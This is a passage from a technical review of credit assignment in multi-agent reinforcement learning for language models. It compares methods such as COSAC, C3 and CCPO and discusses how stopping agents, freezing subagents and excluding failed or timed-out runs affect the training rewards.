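In artificial tasks with known correct credits, a shared reward worked best for two agents, but COSAC did better in larger teams. With 16 agents, the squared error in COSAC's credits was one-thirtieth of the error with a shared reward. The researchers then trained four small language models to agree on the correct answers to ten science questions, chosen because the models initially disagreed about them. COSAC's average reward during training was 0.721, compared with 0.663 for a shared reward, and its final reward was 0.910, compared with 0.838.

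A programming experiment gave a larger but less certain result. COSAC raised the average reward during training from 0.867 to 0.948, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of this gain. In 22 of 30 pairs of training runs, both methods finished with the same reward, so COSAC seems to have helped mostly by speeding up learning.

C3 did worse than a shared reward in these artificial tasks, although it easily beat one in its own paper. The two papers count scores differently. Chen and colleagues allowed each method eight final scores per question, and C3 used the same eight to credit both agents. Deshmukh and colleagues gave each method the same budget but counted extra scores for each agent against C3's, so C3 made fewer updates.

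### A removal for measurement and a stop in training

CCPO removes the Thinker in an extra run, which leaves the original run and its reward unchanged. But stopping an agent during training changes the original run, and therefore the reward every agent learns from.

Suppose the team is right 60% of the time with the Thinker and 40% without it, and a network fault blocks the Thinker's message in a quarter of the training runs. The average shared reward falls to 0.55. Under MAGRPO, the Solver's answers then get an average advantage of −0.15 in runs with a fault and 0.05 in the others, regardless of which answer the Solver wrote. These offsets average to zero but make learning noisier. The Thinker learns nothing from a blocked message, since the message had no effect on the reward.

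COSAC might ignore later stops, because its imaginary continuations come from the agents' own policies, in which nobody gets stopped. In the joint job, which needs both A and B, a model with terms for pairs of actions could learn the correct reward for every combination. If B always chooses to work, COSAC would then value A's work at 3 more than idling, which is correct for the uninterrupted target at any stop rate. A designer who wanted the interrupted target would have to include stops in the continuations.

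Removal is the right test for an operator who wants to know how much stopping an agent would reduce the team's performance. Blocking the Thinker lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points, and Chen and colleagues call this drop a bias. The drop occurs entirely through the Solver, so it is also an agent-specific effect. The test should give the Solver whatever it would receive in a real stop, which might be an error notice instead of an empty message. In the three-agent team, the effect of replacing a message with a fixed placeholder was not detectably different from that of leaving it empty.

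The drop in performance from removing the Thinker can also change as the Solver learns. CCPO rewards the Solver partly for its solo score, so removing the Thinker to measure its contribution may also train the Solver to work without it.

### Frozen agents and excluded runs

One way to avoid giving some agents the wrong credit is to stop training them. The company Moonshot does this with its model Kimi K2.5, in which an orchestrator divides a task among as many as 100 subagents. During training, only the orchestrator learns, from a reward of

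λ₁ × (reward for starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (score for the whole task)

Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero as training continues. The first term counters the orchestrator's tendency to do everything itself, and the second discourages it from starting subagents for no purpose.

Because the subagents are frozen, stopping one can't distort what they learn, but it can still affect what the orchestrator learns. If an operator often stopped subagents early in training, the share of finished subtasks would fall and the orchestrator might learn to delegate less. Kimi reports that the swarm cut running time by 80% in internal tests. That result doesn't show whether freezing improved credit assignment. Testing that would require a comparison with a swarm whose subagents also learned.

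Other developers train the whole team. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains the main agent and its subagents together and gives each subagent a share of the team's advantage based on what its report contributed. Training several agents together can be unstable, however. In *DualSQL* (2026), the agents' output often collapsed into the wrong format. If a run ends with a formatting error, the software trains only on the faulty turn, so that sound reasoning earlier in the run isn't penalized.

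Several recipes leave out runs that failed for reasons unrelated to the agents' work, which amounts to pruning whole episodes. *Maco-RL* (2026) excludes infrastructure failures from both the baseline and the policy update. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains a single programming agent, does the same when the container that runs the agent's code fails to start.

Excluding a run from the baseline changes the credit for the other runs. Suppose a team answers a question four times. Two answers are right, one is wrong, and a server failure ends the fourth run. Without the failed run, the baseline is 0.67, so each correct run gets an advantage of 0.33 and the wrong one gets −0.67. If the failed run counts as a 0, the server failure lowers the baseline to 0.5, which raises the advantage of each correct run to 0.5 and that of the wrong one to −0.5.

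Runs that exceed a time or length limit are different, because the agents' own choices may have caused the overrun. Deleting these runs can bias learning in the same way as deleting stopped episodes. A plan that often leads to timeouts is then judged only on the runs that finish, so it looks better than it is.

Training recipes differ in how they treat runs that exceed a limit. For one group of tasks, *Maco-RL* gives these runs a reward of 0 and still trains on them. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains a single research agent, includes them in the baseline but doesn't update the policy on them. *ScienceIDE* (2026), also for a single agent, skips the update for runs that reach a turn or length limit. Skipping these updates can make training more stable, but the agent then gets no direct penalty for choices that cause delays.

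*QwenGyre* (2026) describes a run in which a subagent was interrupted partway through a programming task. The main agent later found that some of the required software was missing and started another subagent to continue the work. An evaluator scores the files the team leaves behind, so the training system doesn't automatically score such a run as a failure. Training begins only after every run in the group has a valid result. The main agent can therefore get credit for recovering from the interruption, which it couldn't if the training system had deleted the run.
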